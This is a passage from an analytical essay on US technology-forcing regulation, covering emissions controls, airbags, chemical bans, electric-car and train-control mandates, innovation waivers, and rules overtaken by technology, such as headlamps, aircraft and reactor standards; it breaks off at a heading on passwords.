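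A Justice Department memorandum that the Senate Committee on Public Works printed in 1973 quotes internal company papers that cast doubt on the carmakers' claim, made in March 1964, that they could not meet California's standard until 1967. One Ford document acknowledged that the company was already preparing to meet it with its 1966 models, but recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". Chrysler had a working system and had supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars that used it. Its rivals treated this as a breach of their agreement and pressured Chrysler, which rejoined the common front.

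The memorandum is a prosecutor's account, but its most damaging lines come from the companies themselves. The department's lawyers also rejected the accusation that the carmakers had conspired to boycott the four independent devices that California approved in 1964.

The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, without admitting anything. The decree barred them from exchanging unpublished results of applied research on emissions controls, sharing rights to future patents, or agreeing on when to install devices. They also could not file joint statements with a regulatory agency about their ability to meet a standard unless the agency had asked for one in writing. They could still share basic research and testing methods, and buy technology from suppliers.

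The decree had a drawback. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, the historian Lee Vinsel describes an information vacuum in which nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. The EPA had to find out what was possible before it could decide whether the limits were fair, so it held hearings between 1972 and 1975 and demanded documents from the car companies. The companies learned about the state of the art in the process. They must also have duplicated some research, but the net loss was probably small because their earlier cooperation had held back the fastest firm.

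The ban on joint statements very likely made the law easier to enforce. At the 1973 hearings Ford and GM proposed putting catalysts on their California cars, while Chrysler doubted that the devices would last. Ruckelshaus could then hold Ford and GM to their proposal. Chrysler claimed that up to 40% of catalysts had failed in its tests, but conceded in its submission that a car with a failed catalyst sometimes ran better. A single industry position would have hidden those differences. In Kleit's model of enforcement, too, a government can press an industry more easily when its members differ.

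Outside suppliers mattered just as much, because a converter combines a ceramic base, a coating and precious metals, and carmakers had little experience with any of them. The chemical and materials companies Engelhard, W. R. Grace, Universal Oil Products and Corning supplied the know-how. Chemical suppliers had tried to enter the field in the 1960s, but the president of Universal Oil Products recalled that carmakers saw them more as intruders than as helpers. The 1970 law gave them a market. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) found that suppliers were an important source of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over the lead.

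The carmakers still had a choice of designs. Ford used a converter with a solid honeycomb and GM used one filled with pellets, while Honda met the interim limits with a new engine design instead of a converter. A rule requiring one particular device would have ruled out at least some of these designs.

The consent decree outlasted the first round of limits. In 1981 a federal court withdrew its approval of a plan to let the decree lapse because the Justice Department had skipped a legally required step, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The next year, the parties agreed on the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

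### The airbag mandate

An airbag system senses a sudden deceleration and fills a cushion with gas before the occupant hits the steering wheel or dashboard. It was appealing in 1970 because it required no action from the occupant. About four in five cars had seat belts, but only 25–30% of motorists were known to wear them.

The 1970 rule required "passive" restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. Carmakers had to show that a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall would escape specified injuries in a frontal crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour. Officials had made clear that they expected airbags, but carmakers could use any passive restraint that passed the test.

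In October 1971 NHTSA gave carmakers an easier option, an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. Ford chose the interlock. GM went further with airbags than any other carmaker. It fitted them to 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests in model year 1973, ordered 100,000 sensor systems, and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models. It sold only about 10,000 cars with them over three years, even though choosing an airbag let buyers avoid the interlock, which drivers hated. GM stopped offering the option and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule. Congress barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock in 1974.

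NHTSA cancelled the passive restraint rule in 1981, under the Reagan administration. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons and told it to reconsider airbags. NHTSA brought the rule back in 1984, requiring passive restraints in 10% of 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and all 1990 models. Automatic seat belts also complied.

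Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. Congress did not specifically require airbags until 1991, when it mandated them for the driver and front passenger in all cars built from September 1997. Carmakers had therefore already chosen the airbag before the prescriptive rule, which extended it to the remaining cars.

### Why the outcomes differed

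David Gerard and Lester Lave think the gap between the two programmes came from how the government ran them. In *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), they conclude that differences in the complexity or cost of the technologies did not produce it. In earlier work, they argued that the EPA was more credible because a long delay to its limits needed an act of Congress, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own rule.

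The events mostly fit. NHTSA weakened its rule in 1971 and cancelled it ten years later without a vote in Congress, while the head of the EPA could grant only a one-year extension. But the difference is one of degree, because Congress was also willing to give way. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes unmet standards, slipping deadlines and enforcement severely hampered by court disputes. Carmakers could reasonably have expected some relief from both agencies, but not that the EPA would drop its limits entirely.

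Courts weakened NHTSA too. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst attribute its early retreat from rulemaking largely to heavy losses in lawsuits that companies brought before its rules took effect. By the mid-1980s the agency had mostly turned to recalling defective cars, which judges readily supported. When it returned to making rules, it largely required carmakers to make wider use of existing safety technology. The EPA had also lost in court, in 1973, but within two months it set limits that still put catalysts on California's cars.

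John Graham, in a 1989 study that Lee and colleagues discuss, credited consumers instead. By the late 1980s carmakers thought buyers would pay more for safety, and GM's poor airbag sales in the 1970s suggest that buyers would not have done so earlier. But demand can't explain why the exhaust limits worked and catalytic converters spread. Phil Myers, an engineering professor, wrote in 1970 that a buyer "will not voluntarily pay extra for a car with emissions control", since nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

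The dates also don't separate the effect of demand from that of the mandate. Chrysler adopted airbags just as the 1984 rule was phasing in, when the company had to fit some kind of passive restraint to a growing share of its cars. Plausibly, the rule made carmakers install a passive restraint, and demand made them choose airbags over automatic belts.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. They argue that having an airbag in a showroom in 1973 did not prove the technology was ready, because the system needed close work between carmakers and suppliers. They have a point about safety. Critics in the 1970s worried about occupants sitting too close to the bag or out of position, and in 1998 Congress ordered changes to reduce the danger to infants and children. But the catalyst of 1973 was also unfinished. It failed often in tests, and its successor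 had to control nitrogen oxides as well as carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

Credibility therefore explains the most, but the substitutes that regulators accepted also mattered. The interlock let carmakers comply using the belts they already had, so from 1971 the safety rule no longer forced much new work. The EPA's interim limits were weaker than the original target but still required new work. A regulator that offers a substitute for a hard standard has to check whether firms could meet it without learning anything.

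### Patents as evidence of forcing

The same team also tried to measure whether the two mandates stimulated invention. Among US patents applied for from 1968 to 1998, they found 2,108 on emissions control and 6,357 on car safety. The safety patents include 2,342 on airbags, as well as others on tyres, bumpers and theft protection.

Lee and colleagues then fitted equations that predict the number of patents in a year from the previous year's cost of the required devices (a proxy for how strict the rules were), the total number of car patents, and a separate adjustment for almost every year. A 10% higher device cost went with about 3.5% more safety patents and about 9% more airbag patents. They count the airbag result against Graham's account because that account relied on interviews. They found no reliable relationship for emissions, and suspect that the 1980s, when the limits hardly tightened,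 diluted the average.

The finding that cost predicted safety patents but not emissions patents is weak evidence on both counts. The emissions equation estimates 31 coefficients from only 31 yearly totals, so it would fit any data perfectly. Twenty-eight of the coefficients each apply to a single year, which leaves three years, 1970, 1983 and 1998, to determine the effect of cost. The safety equation has nearly the same problem, since all but two of the years between 1965 and 2000 have their own coefficient.

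Another problem with the safety result is that its cost measure may reflect customer demand as well as regulation. Spending on airbags rose when carmakers began fitting them widely, and Graham argues that they did so partly to please customers.

Lee and colleagues base their case for emissions on timing instead. The yearly adjustments, which in effect measure patenting after a rough correction for activity across the car industry, rose in the early 1970s to a peak in 1976 and rose again to a second peak in 1993. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that firms invented ahead of the 1980–81 and 1994 limits.

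Nobody filing a patent in 1976 could have been working towards the 1980 and 1981 deadlines, because Congress did not set those dates until August 1977. The deadline in force in 1976 was model year 1978. A peak in patents two years earlier still fits with firms inventing ahead of a deadline, and the decline after 1977 fits with the delay having reduced the pressure on them.

The types of patent make the timing more convincing. Patents on catalysts peaked in 1973, two years before catalysts reached most new cars. Patents on electronic engine control, which three-way catalysts need, peaked in 1976. The law made these problems urgent in the same order, which a general boom in car patents would not obviously produce. Fuel prices are a serious rival explanation for the electronics patents, though, because better engine control also saves petrol, which became much more expensive after 1973.

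Airbag patents rose and fell with the airbag mandate. After the same rough correction, they were high from 1971 to 1973, fell below the level of the baseline years in 1974, reached their lowest point in 1983 and stayed below the baseline until 1989. Seat-belt patents held up through the rest of the 1970s. This is what one would expect if inventors were responding to the rule, since carmakers could by then comply with belts and an interlock. It also supports Gerard and Lave, since airbag research declined after NHTSA wavered. But falling airbag sales could have had the same effect.

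A second paper on emissions, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), let the effect of cost on patenting differ between seven periods. Higher costs clearly went with more patents only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two laws that tightened the limits most. This held for both carmakers and suppliers, and suppliers accounted for somewhat more than half of the patents.

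The cost data undermine this apparent repair of the earlier result. The paper assumes that device costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972 and from 1984 to 1994, so its measure of stringency hardly changed in either of the periods that matter. A constant cost can't explain a rise in patents. The estimate for 1990–93 probably shows only that inventors filed a lot of patents in those years, which was already clear from the counts.

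*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), the journal article that grew out of this work, covers only emissions. It reports that both carmakers and suppliers innovated under the limits, and that American firms became more innovative than their foreign rivals only temporarily, in the early phase. It still says the findings "strongly imply" that technology-forcing rules can drive firms to invest in innovation. Unless the article replaced the cost measure, its statistics are open to the same objection. The company commitments and test results from 1973 are better evidence, since they show firms building catalyst plants for a deadline they were still fighting.

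Even a sound count of patents would not show whether the extra research on emissions came at the expense of the companies' other research, and Lee and colleagues say in the working papers that they cannot tell. If it did, the law that made exhaust cleaner may also have slowed progress elsewhere, possibly including in crash safety.

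## Other mandates set ahead of the technology: chemicals, refrigerants, electric cars and train control

Catalytic converters and airbags both came from the car industry. American regulators have also set targets ahead of the technology for chemical plants and railways, and California has done the same for electric cars. Some of these industries complied within two years, and others took more than a decade.

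### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that chemical plants turn into PVC, the plastic used in pipes and flooring. In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The federal workplace limit was then 500 parts per million (ppm). In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut it to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Four days later, an industry-funded study reported the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

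Nobody knew how to reach that level. The Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), which ruled on the appeal against the limit, quotes OSHA's admission that it had no evidence that any manufacturer had reached 1 ppm. Goodrich had cut average levels in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm by that summer. OSHA's own consultant doubted that PVC plants could get below about 10–15 ppm.

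The industry's warnings were more dramatic. In March 1974 the chemical manufacturers' association described any limit below 50 ppm as "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". In July a witness for Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs. Both statements appear in the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*, a page on an advocacy site that collects such warnings.

The manufacturers sued and lost. The judges wrote that companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The court did delay the limit from 1 January to 1 April 1975, according to ELR's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA*.

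The main industries complied fully within 18 months of the rule and spent $228–278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation and automated the cleaning of reactors, which workers had often done by climbing inside and chipping plastic off the walls.

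Within a year, PVC makers were commercially using an important new process that had not been foreseen in the rulemaking. The process, called "stripping", removes leftover vinyl chloride from the plastic resin. It also largely solved the problem for the many firms that make products from PVC, because much less gas escaped when they heated the resin.

PVC makers did most of this work themselves, usually by adapting techniques that they or others already had. The rule also let workers wear respirators where engineering could not bring the level in the air down to 1 ppm. But OSHA required plants to install every feasible engineering control first, whereas the seat-belt interlock let carmakers avoid work on airbags.

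### PCBs and CFCs

A 1976 law banned the manufacture of PCBs from January 1979, by which time Monsanto had already closed its plant. Ashford and colleagues report that Dow Corning and General Electric independently developed a silicone insulating fluid to replace PCBs in transformers, while capacitor makers, some working with chemical companies, developed four other fluids. The capacitor fluids burned more easily than PCBs, so the manufacturers had to add a pressure switch to stop capacitors exploding.

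The ban probably deserves only part of the credit. Ashford and Heaton (1979), in *The Effects of Health and Environmental Regulation on Technological Change*, found that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity was pushing users away from PCBs well before the 1976 law. After Monsanto left the market, transformer and capacitor makers could have imported PCBs, but almost none did.

CFCs were used in spray cans, refrigerators and electronics cleaning, but they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. American Cyanamid developed a propellant that used carbon dioxide, and firms outside the chemical industry developed a pump that needed no propellant and cost less. Ashford and colleagues count the pump as a radical innovation. But many manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, which were already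 in use.

Refrigerators and car air conditioners had no such easy replacement. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986, as governments were negotiating a treaty, it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was enough demand for them.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, bringing the deadline for developed countries to end nearly all CFC production forward to January 1996. Those countries met the deadline, apart from small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

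The established producers did much of the work on refrigerants. DuPont and its British rival ICI were selling a substitute by the early 1990s, about when DuPont had said it would be possible. In electronics, Petroferm, a small Florida company, worked with AT&T on a cleaning fluid made from citrus peel. As with PCBs, the substitutes had a drawback, because the new refrigerants are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

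### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. These had to make up 2% of the cars they offered in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had shown a prototype that January, but it ran on lead-acid batteries, the heavy kind used to start petrol engines.

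The carmakers said that batteries cost too much and few people would buy a car with such a short range. In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised the board that better batteries would not be ready for 1998. The board dropped the 1998 and 2001 quotas in March 1996 and kept the 10% quota for 2003. In return, the carmakers promised to put a limited number of demonstration cars on the road.

The 2003 quota didn't last either. The board let carmakers meet most of it with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Carmakers sued, a federal judge blocked the rules in 2002, and the board rewrote them in 2003. General Motors took back its leased electric cars and crushed most of them. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars did not pass 10% of new sales in California until 2021.

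The lithium-ion battery that made this possible came from portable electronics. Sony began selling it for those devices in 1991, and Tesla built its first car around thousands of similar small cells. But the mandate did help Tesla survive. A carmaker that beat its quota could sell credits to those that fell short. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla earned about $68 million from these credits and made a profit of about $11 million. Without the credits, it would have reported a loss.

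California's mandate therefore failed on its original terms but partly succeeded over a much longer period. The board could not make batteries improve by 1998, but it created a market that rewarded a newcomer once batteries had improved. The latest version of the mandate would have required all new cars to be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrids by 2035. In June 2025 the federal government revoked the permission California needed to enforce it, and the state sued.

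### Positive train control

Positive train control is a system that automatically slows or stops a train when the driver fails to. In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress ordered railways to install the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried regular passenger trains or the most dangerous chemicals. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people were working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

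The basic technology existed. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was using such a system on parts of its line between Washington and Boston, and BNSF, a freight railway, had federal approval for another. Railways objected mostly to the cost and the deadline. Their objection to the cost had merit, since the Federal Railroad Administration itself estimated that the cost would be about twenty times the safety benefits.

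They were also right about the deadline. Freight and passenger companies run trains on one another's tracks, so every locomotive had to work with every owner's equipment. The railways also needed radio frequencies, precise maps of the track and thousands of new antennas. In 2013 federal regulators delayed the antennas for about a year because the railways had not completed reviews that protect historic and tribal sites.

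In autumn 2015 several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals if the deadline stood. Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. The economic models predict this kind of retreat. But Congress had attached conditions, and in December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it. Suppliers provided much of the technology, and most of the large freight railways used a system that Wabtec, a rail equipment company, had developed from its work with BNSF.

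### What separated quick compliance from slippage

| Mandate | Original target | When industry met it | Main source of the new technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinyl chloride limit | 1 ppm in 1975 | By about 1976 | PVC makers |
| PCB ban | No manufacture from 1979 | Before the deadline | Electrical firms and chemical firms other than Monsanto |
| Montreal Protocol | Half of CFCs by the end of the 1990s | Early, with almost all gone by 1996 | CFC producers and users |
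| California electric cars | 10% of new cars in 2003 | 2021, counting plug-in hybrids | Makers of batteries for portable electronics |
| Positive train control | End of 2015 | End of 2020 | Rail equipment suppliers |

These mandates differ most clearly in whether a substitute was already foreseeable. PVC makers could combine known methods, and chemists had already identified candidate replacements for CFCs. California's regulators needed a much better battery, and nobody could predict when one would be ready. Train control was also foreseeable in 2008, but railways still missed the deadline by five years.

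Coordination probably explains the difference. Each of the 37 PVC plants could reach 1 ppm without waiting for the others, whereas one railway's system was of limited use until it worked with its neighbours' systems. The CFC producers had to coordinate too, and they pooled the toxicity testing of their new compounds, which left each with less work. The treaty also capped CFCs in all the main producing countries, so no producer had much to gain by holding out.

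A single measurable target helps because firms know when they have finished. In 1984, for example, OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. Some experts wanted about 0.1 ppm, but instruments could not reliably measure levels below OSHA's limit. Concern about the gas soon led to better instruments, which the rule also encouraged. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the case for a stricter limit would have been stronger if people had foreseen this improvement. Railways installing train control had no single number to meet. They had to show that a large system of radios, software and brakes would prevent four kinds of accident.

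Outside suppliers matter most when the regulated firm has little to gain from changing. Monsanto left the business, but its customers still needed an insulating fluid and would pay for one. California's carmakers, however, could get relief from the mandate by showing that no supplier had a good enough battery.

These explanations fit the histories well, but five cases can't show which factor matters most. Enforcement also differed. OSHA kept its limit after the industry sued, while California and Congress both eased their rules shortly before or at the deadline.

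### Why firms rarely used innovation waivers

Congress added innovation waivers to the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act in 1977. A waiver suspended a plant's fines for a fixed period while the plant tried a new method, and the firm kept any savings if the method was cheaper.

Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant could get up to seven years to try a new method of cutting pollution, plus up to three more to install conventional equipment if the method failed. An existing plant could get up to five years past its normal deadline, with no extra time after a failure. Either way, the method had to have a good chance of cutting pollution more than the rule required, or of making the required cut at lower cost.

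A study for the Department of Commerce, which Ashford and colleagues summarise, counted only five applications from new plants by January 1980 and about 18 from existing ones. The EPA had approved one of them.

Part of the problem was that an applicant for a new plant had to show both that its method had not been "adequately demonstrated" and that it "will operate effectively", and the EPA gave no guidance on how to satisfy both conditions. The time limits also discouraged radical ideas, which take longer to develop.

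The EPA had its enforcement office handle the waivers. The office feared a flood of applications from firms that only wanted to avoid fines, so it read the provisions narrowly and did little to publicise them. The fear had some basis, since many applicants did mistake the waivers for automatic exemptions. But there was no flood of applications, and applicants often waited years for an answer.

In November 1977, the power company Penelec applied to clean the coal for its Homer City plant in Pennsylvania instead of fitting scrubbers. The EPA took several years to decide whether this was innovative, because coal cleaning was an old idea and only the combination and scale were new. Penelec eventually cut its sulphur dioxide emissions from more than 3.0 pounds per million British thermal units to 1.4, still above the limit of 1.2. The EPA chose not to fine the company because it had made an honest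 effort and its method cost less and produced less waste.

Ashford and colleagues recommend clear eligibility criteria, quick decisions and a specialist team outside the enforcement office. They also point out that a waiver attracts firms only if they can't easily get a delay without innovating. Plants could often win extensions for other reasons, so they had little need to attempt anything difficult. I think this is their most important explanation, because better paperwork would not have fixed it. The early record mostly shows that the EPA ran the waivers badly, and is too thin to show whether a well-run programme would work.

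### Selection bias in the case histories

One objection is that people write about mandates like the vinyl chloride limit because they worked. Ashford and Heaton's 1979 study gives some idea of how much this selection matters. They first interviewed ten companies, many of them chosen because they had responded inventively to rules on lead, mercury, PCBs or vinyl chloride, and then forty more picked at random from the same industries.

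Almost all the responses in the study fell into the "least novel" category, and most firms adapted technology that was already available. The vinyl chloride limit was the only important case the study found of a standard that required something no firm was yet doing. The few radically new technologies mostly failed, including a device that trapped lead in car exhaust. *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry* (Ashford and Heaton, 1983) adds that regulators set most environmental and safety rules at a level industry could already reach, and that lawsuits and exemptions often delayed compliance for years. The famous cases are therefore not typical, partly because few rules required anything new.

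The best evidence against the optimistic collections concerns lead. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace limit for airborne lead from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. In their 1985 article, Ashford and colleagues listed the new limit among the rules that had produced radical innovation and praised it for reviving a mature industry. Their examples included new processes at secondary smelters, the plants that recover lead from old batteries.

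Ten years later, the Office of Technology Assessment found that most secondary smelters did not even meet the old limit of 200. OSHA had counted on two new processes, but the only American smelter using one of them had gone bankrupt, and the other process was still not ready. Smelters had spent at most $20 million on new equipment, compared with an official forecast of about $150 million, and relied on respirators instead. The price of lead had fallen sharply, OSHA's enforcement had been limited, and many small smelters had closed. Workers had much less lead in their blood than in the 1970s, but cleaner air in the plants was only part of the reason.

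Ashford and colleagues had only three cases of radical innovation, so if lead is at best a mixed result, the pattern they drew from their ten rules looks much weaker. Their article may have been a fair summary in 1985, when some of the new processes still looked promising. Anyone who judges a mandate a few years after it starts risks the same mistake.

The Office of Technology Assessment's collection is more trustworthy, because it compared OSHA's forecasts for eight standards with what happened and reported the failures. Ashford sat on its advisory panel, so it was not the work of opponents of regulation. It found that standards OSHA judged feasible usually were, and often cost less than expected. The textile industry met the cotton dust limit for about $83 million a year instead of the expected $280 million, because it was already replacing its machines to compete with foreign mills. But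 costs can also be low because firms never complied, as with the smelters.

The study also describes a 1988 OSHA rule that allowed factories to use sensors that start a metal press automatically once the operator's hands are clear, provided that an independent body certified the system. By 1995 no organisation had offered to certify the systems, apparently because insurers and testing companies feared lawsuits if a worker got hurt. As a result, no American factory had installed the technology on its presses, though European factories had used it successfully.

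Collections of failed predictions, such as the Cry Wolf Project's quotations, are useful evidence that industries exaggerate, but they can't show how often industry warnings are wrong because they leave out the accurate ones. For example, DuPont's estimate for CFC substitutes was about right, and the railways correctly warned that they would miss the 2015 train control deadline.

Outside safety, the largest failure is probably the American mandate for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant waste and grasses. In 2007 Congress required 100 million gallons in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022. Producers never found a cheap way to make it in bulk, and the EPA cut the quota every year. For 2022 it required 0.63 billion gallons, most of which came from gas collected at sites such as landfills. Congress had let the EPA lower the quota whenever it expected production to fall short, so companies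 faced little penalty for failing to develop the fuel.

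## Rules that the technology overtook: headlamps, aircraft, reactors and computer security

A rule can also fail because technology improves and the rule doesn't change. The harm depends mostly on whether using the better method would break the rule. American headlamp standards kept a safer kind of lamp off the road for years, and people cite them as proof that regulation freezes technology. People also cite American limits on chemicals in workplace air, many of which have not changed since 1971, but factories may keep their air cleaner than those limits require.

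### Headlamps

The United States has fallen behind on headlamps twice. From 1940, American rules required sealed beams, one-piece lamps that drivers had to replace whole when the filament burned out. Halogen headlamps appeared in 1962, but NHTSA did not allow lamps with replaceable halogen bulbs until 1983, after Ford petitioned for them.

The second delay concerned adaptive beams. A headlamp has to light the road without dazzling other drivers, and the federal standard managed this trade-off by requiring an upper and a lower beam and setting minimum and maximum amounts of light in particular directions. An adaptive beam largely removes the trade-off. A camera finds other vehicles, and the lamp dims the part of the beam that would hit them and leaves the rest at full strength.

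European regulators permitted adaptive headlamp beams in 2006. American carmakers were unsure whether the federal standard allowed them, and NHTSA had never formally answered the question, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022). Toyota petitioned for a change in March 2013. NHTSA proposed one in October 2018 and issued the final rule in February 2022, almost nine years after the petition and 16 years after Europe. Volkswagen and BMW had meanwhile asked for temporary exemptions to sell a limited number of cars with the lamps. NHTSA denied both requests on the day it published the final rule, so the exemption process, like the EPA's innovation waivers, helped no one in practice.

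Few of these lamps are on the road, even though they are now legal. In Europe, an engineer drives the car on public roads and judges whether the beams dazzle anyone. NHTSA could not copy that test, because American carmakers certify their own cars and the law requires objective standards. It instead wrote a track test that uses light meters and includes real curves, which the industry's own test lacks. It also declined to adopt Europe's higher limit on upper-beam brightness.

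By August 2026 only Rivian and Tesla offered adaptive beams in the United States, according to Axios' *Rivian's smart headlights outshine in the U.S* (2026). Rivian was the first to do so, in 2024. Audi, which introduced a version of the technology in 2013, planned to bring it to two of its U.S. models later in 2026. Matthew Brumbelow, an engineer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Axios that carmakers still could not use most existing systems in the United States, and that a compliant one would probably be "more complex and less effective at the same time".

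Rivian's experience suggests that the test is hard mainly for firms that already have a design. The company designed its lamps for the American rules from the start and revised its software every two weeks until the lamps passed every test, which it says took months. Firms with a European system have to redesign working hardware for one market.

Safety probably suffered, but nobody knows by how much. About 29% of American road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads, though alcohol and fatigue contributed to many of them. Most drivers use their high beams too little, a problem adaptive beams would fix. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a car with adaptive beams caused significantly less glare than two vehicles with ordinary low beams. NHTSA decided that it could not quantify the benefits.

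### Small aircraft

Certification rules for small aircraft became outdated too, but the regulator made more exceptions. Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations covers planes with up to 19 passenger seats. By the 2000s it contained hundreds of detailed requirements, written mostly with conventional engines in mind. For example, it listed the fuel and oil gauges a plane needed, although electric motors use no fuel.

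A manufacturer with an unusual design had to persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case by case. Part 23 required a single-engine plane to be able to recover from a spin. Cirrus instead fitted its SR20 with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft, and in 1998 the FAA accepted that this provided an equivalent level of safety. The old rules therefore did not block one of the best-known safety inventions in light aviation.

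Smaller improvements had more trouble because approval cost a lot compared with the device itself. Loss of control in flight is the leading cause of fatal accidents in small planes, and an angle-of-attack indicator warns a pilot that the wing is about to stall. The indicators were already common on military aircraft, and people who built their own planes could install them freely because homebuilt planes do not have to meet Part 23. Few owners of factory-built planes installed one until the FAA simplified the approval in 2014.

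In 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to rewrite Part 23 by December 2015. The agency published the new rules a year late, in December 2016, and they took effect in August 2017. They replaced most of the design details with goals. For instance, a single-engine plane must not tend to leave controlled flight by accident. The manufacturer proposes a way to show this, usually an FAA-accepted standard from ASTM International, a private standards body.

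The detail therefore still exists, but the FAA can accept a revised ASTM standard without rewriting the regulation. Any effect on accidents will take decades to appear, because manufacturers worldwide deliver fewer than 2,000 new piston-engined planes a year, while the American fleet has well over 100,000, many of them decades old. The 2014 change for the indicators may well have done more for safety so far, since it applied to planes people already owned.

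### Nuclear reactors

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat. In 1974 American regulators set a performance standard for such an accident, which included a maximum tube temperature of 2,200°F. Plant owners could not test every reactor by breaking a pipe, so they had to calculate the result, and the regulators prescribed the calculation in a document called Appendix K. Owners had to assume, for example, that the fuel would give off 1.2 times as much heat as a draft industry standard of October 1971 predicted.

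Later research showed that the prescribed method greatly overestimated the temperatures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in the Federal Register (1988) that the method might have led to worse cooling systems and operating procedures, and that it forced some reactors to run at lower power than they safely could. The prescribed method was the only standard route for about 14 years, until the NRC began in 1988 to accept realistic models as well. To use one, a reactor's owner had to estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits.

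The effect on safety was probably small. The NRC judged a large pipe break so unlikely that the choice of method hardly changed the risk to the public. It argued that money spent on unnecessary margin could have improved safety elsewhere, but admitted that this benefit was hard to quantify. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island partly supports the argument. It began with a small leak through a stuck valve, and investigators criticised the industry and its regulator for concentrating on large breaks. But that was a mistake about which accidents to study, and a realistic model of a large break would not have corrected it.

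A prescribed method can also contain errors. The NRC found that one equation listed in Appendix K overestimated how fast water removes heat in some conditions, which made the fuel look cooler than it would be. It took the equation off the list but let owners with approved models keep using it, because the rest of the calculation was so conservative. Owners would lose that permission only if they changed the model and the change lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

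Owners were slow to use their new freedom. In 2000, 12 years after the change, the NRC reported that most cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K. The current regulation in the eCFR (the official online code) still allows this approach. An owner who did not want to run a reactor at higher power had little reason to pay for a new analysis.

A larger difficulty was that the licensing rules as a whole assumed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as the coolant. Companies that wanted to cool a reactor with gas or molten salt needed numerous exemptions (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). The rules slowed these projects but did not make them impossible, and in December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a permit to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt.

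Congress ordered a new licensing framework in 2019. The NRC approved it, as Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 took effect on 29 April and applies to any type of reactor. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that their design meets them, as the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. It is optional, and the two older licensing routes remain open. NRC officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less, but no reactor has yet completed the process.

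It is hard to say whether the old rules made nuclear power less safe. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) reports that only two reactors approved under the 1989 licensing process have reached commercial operation. High construction costs and cheap natural gas explain much of that. Many newer designs can shed heat without pumps, which should make them safer, but too few of these reactors exist to prove it.

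Updating a rule can also lower its demands. The draft of Part 53 would have required operators to run a programme to keep the public's exposure to radioactive releases "as low as reasonably achievable". The final version still requires a programme to control releases but omits that standard, because the NRC considers its general radiation rules sufficient. A 2025 executive order had directed the agency to reconsider the principle and to license reactors faster. The NRC has since proposed a much broader, 553-page overhaul. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) described it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation.

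### Passwords

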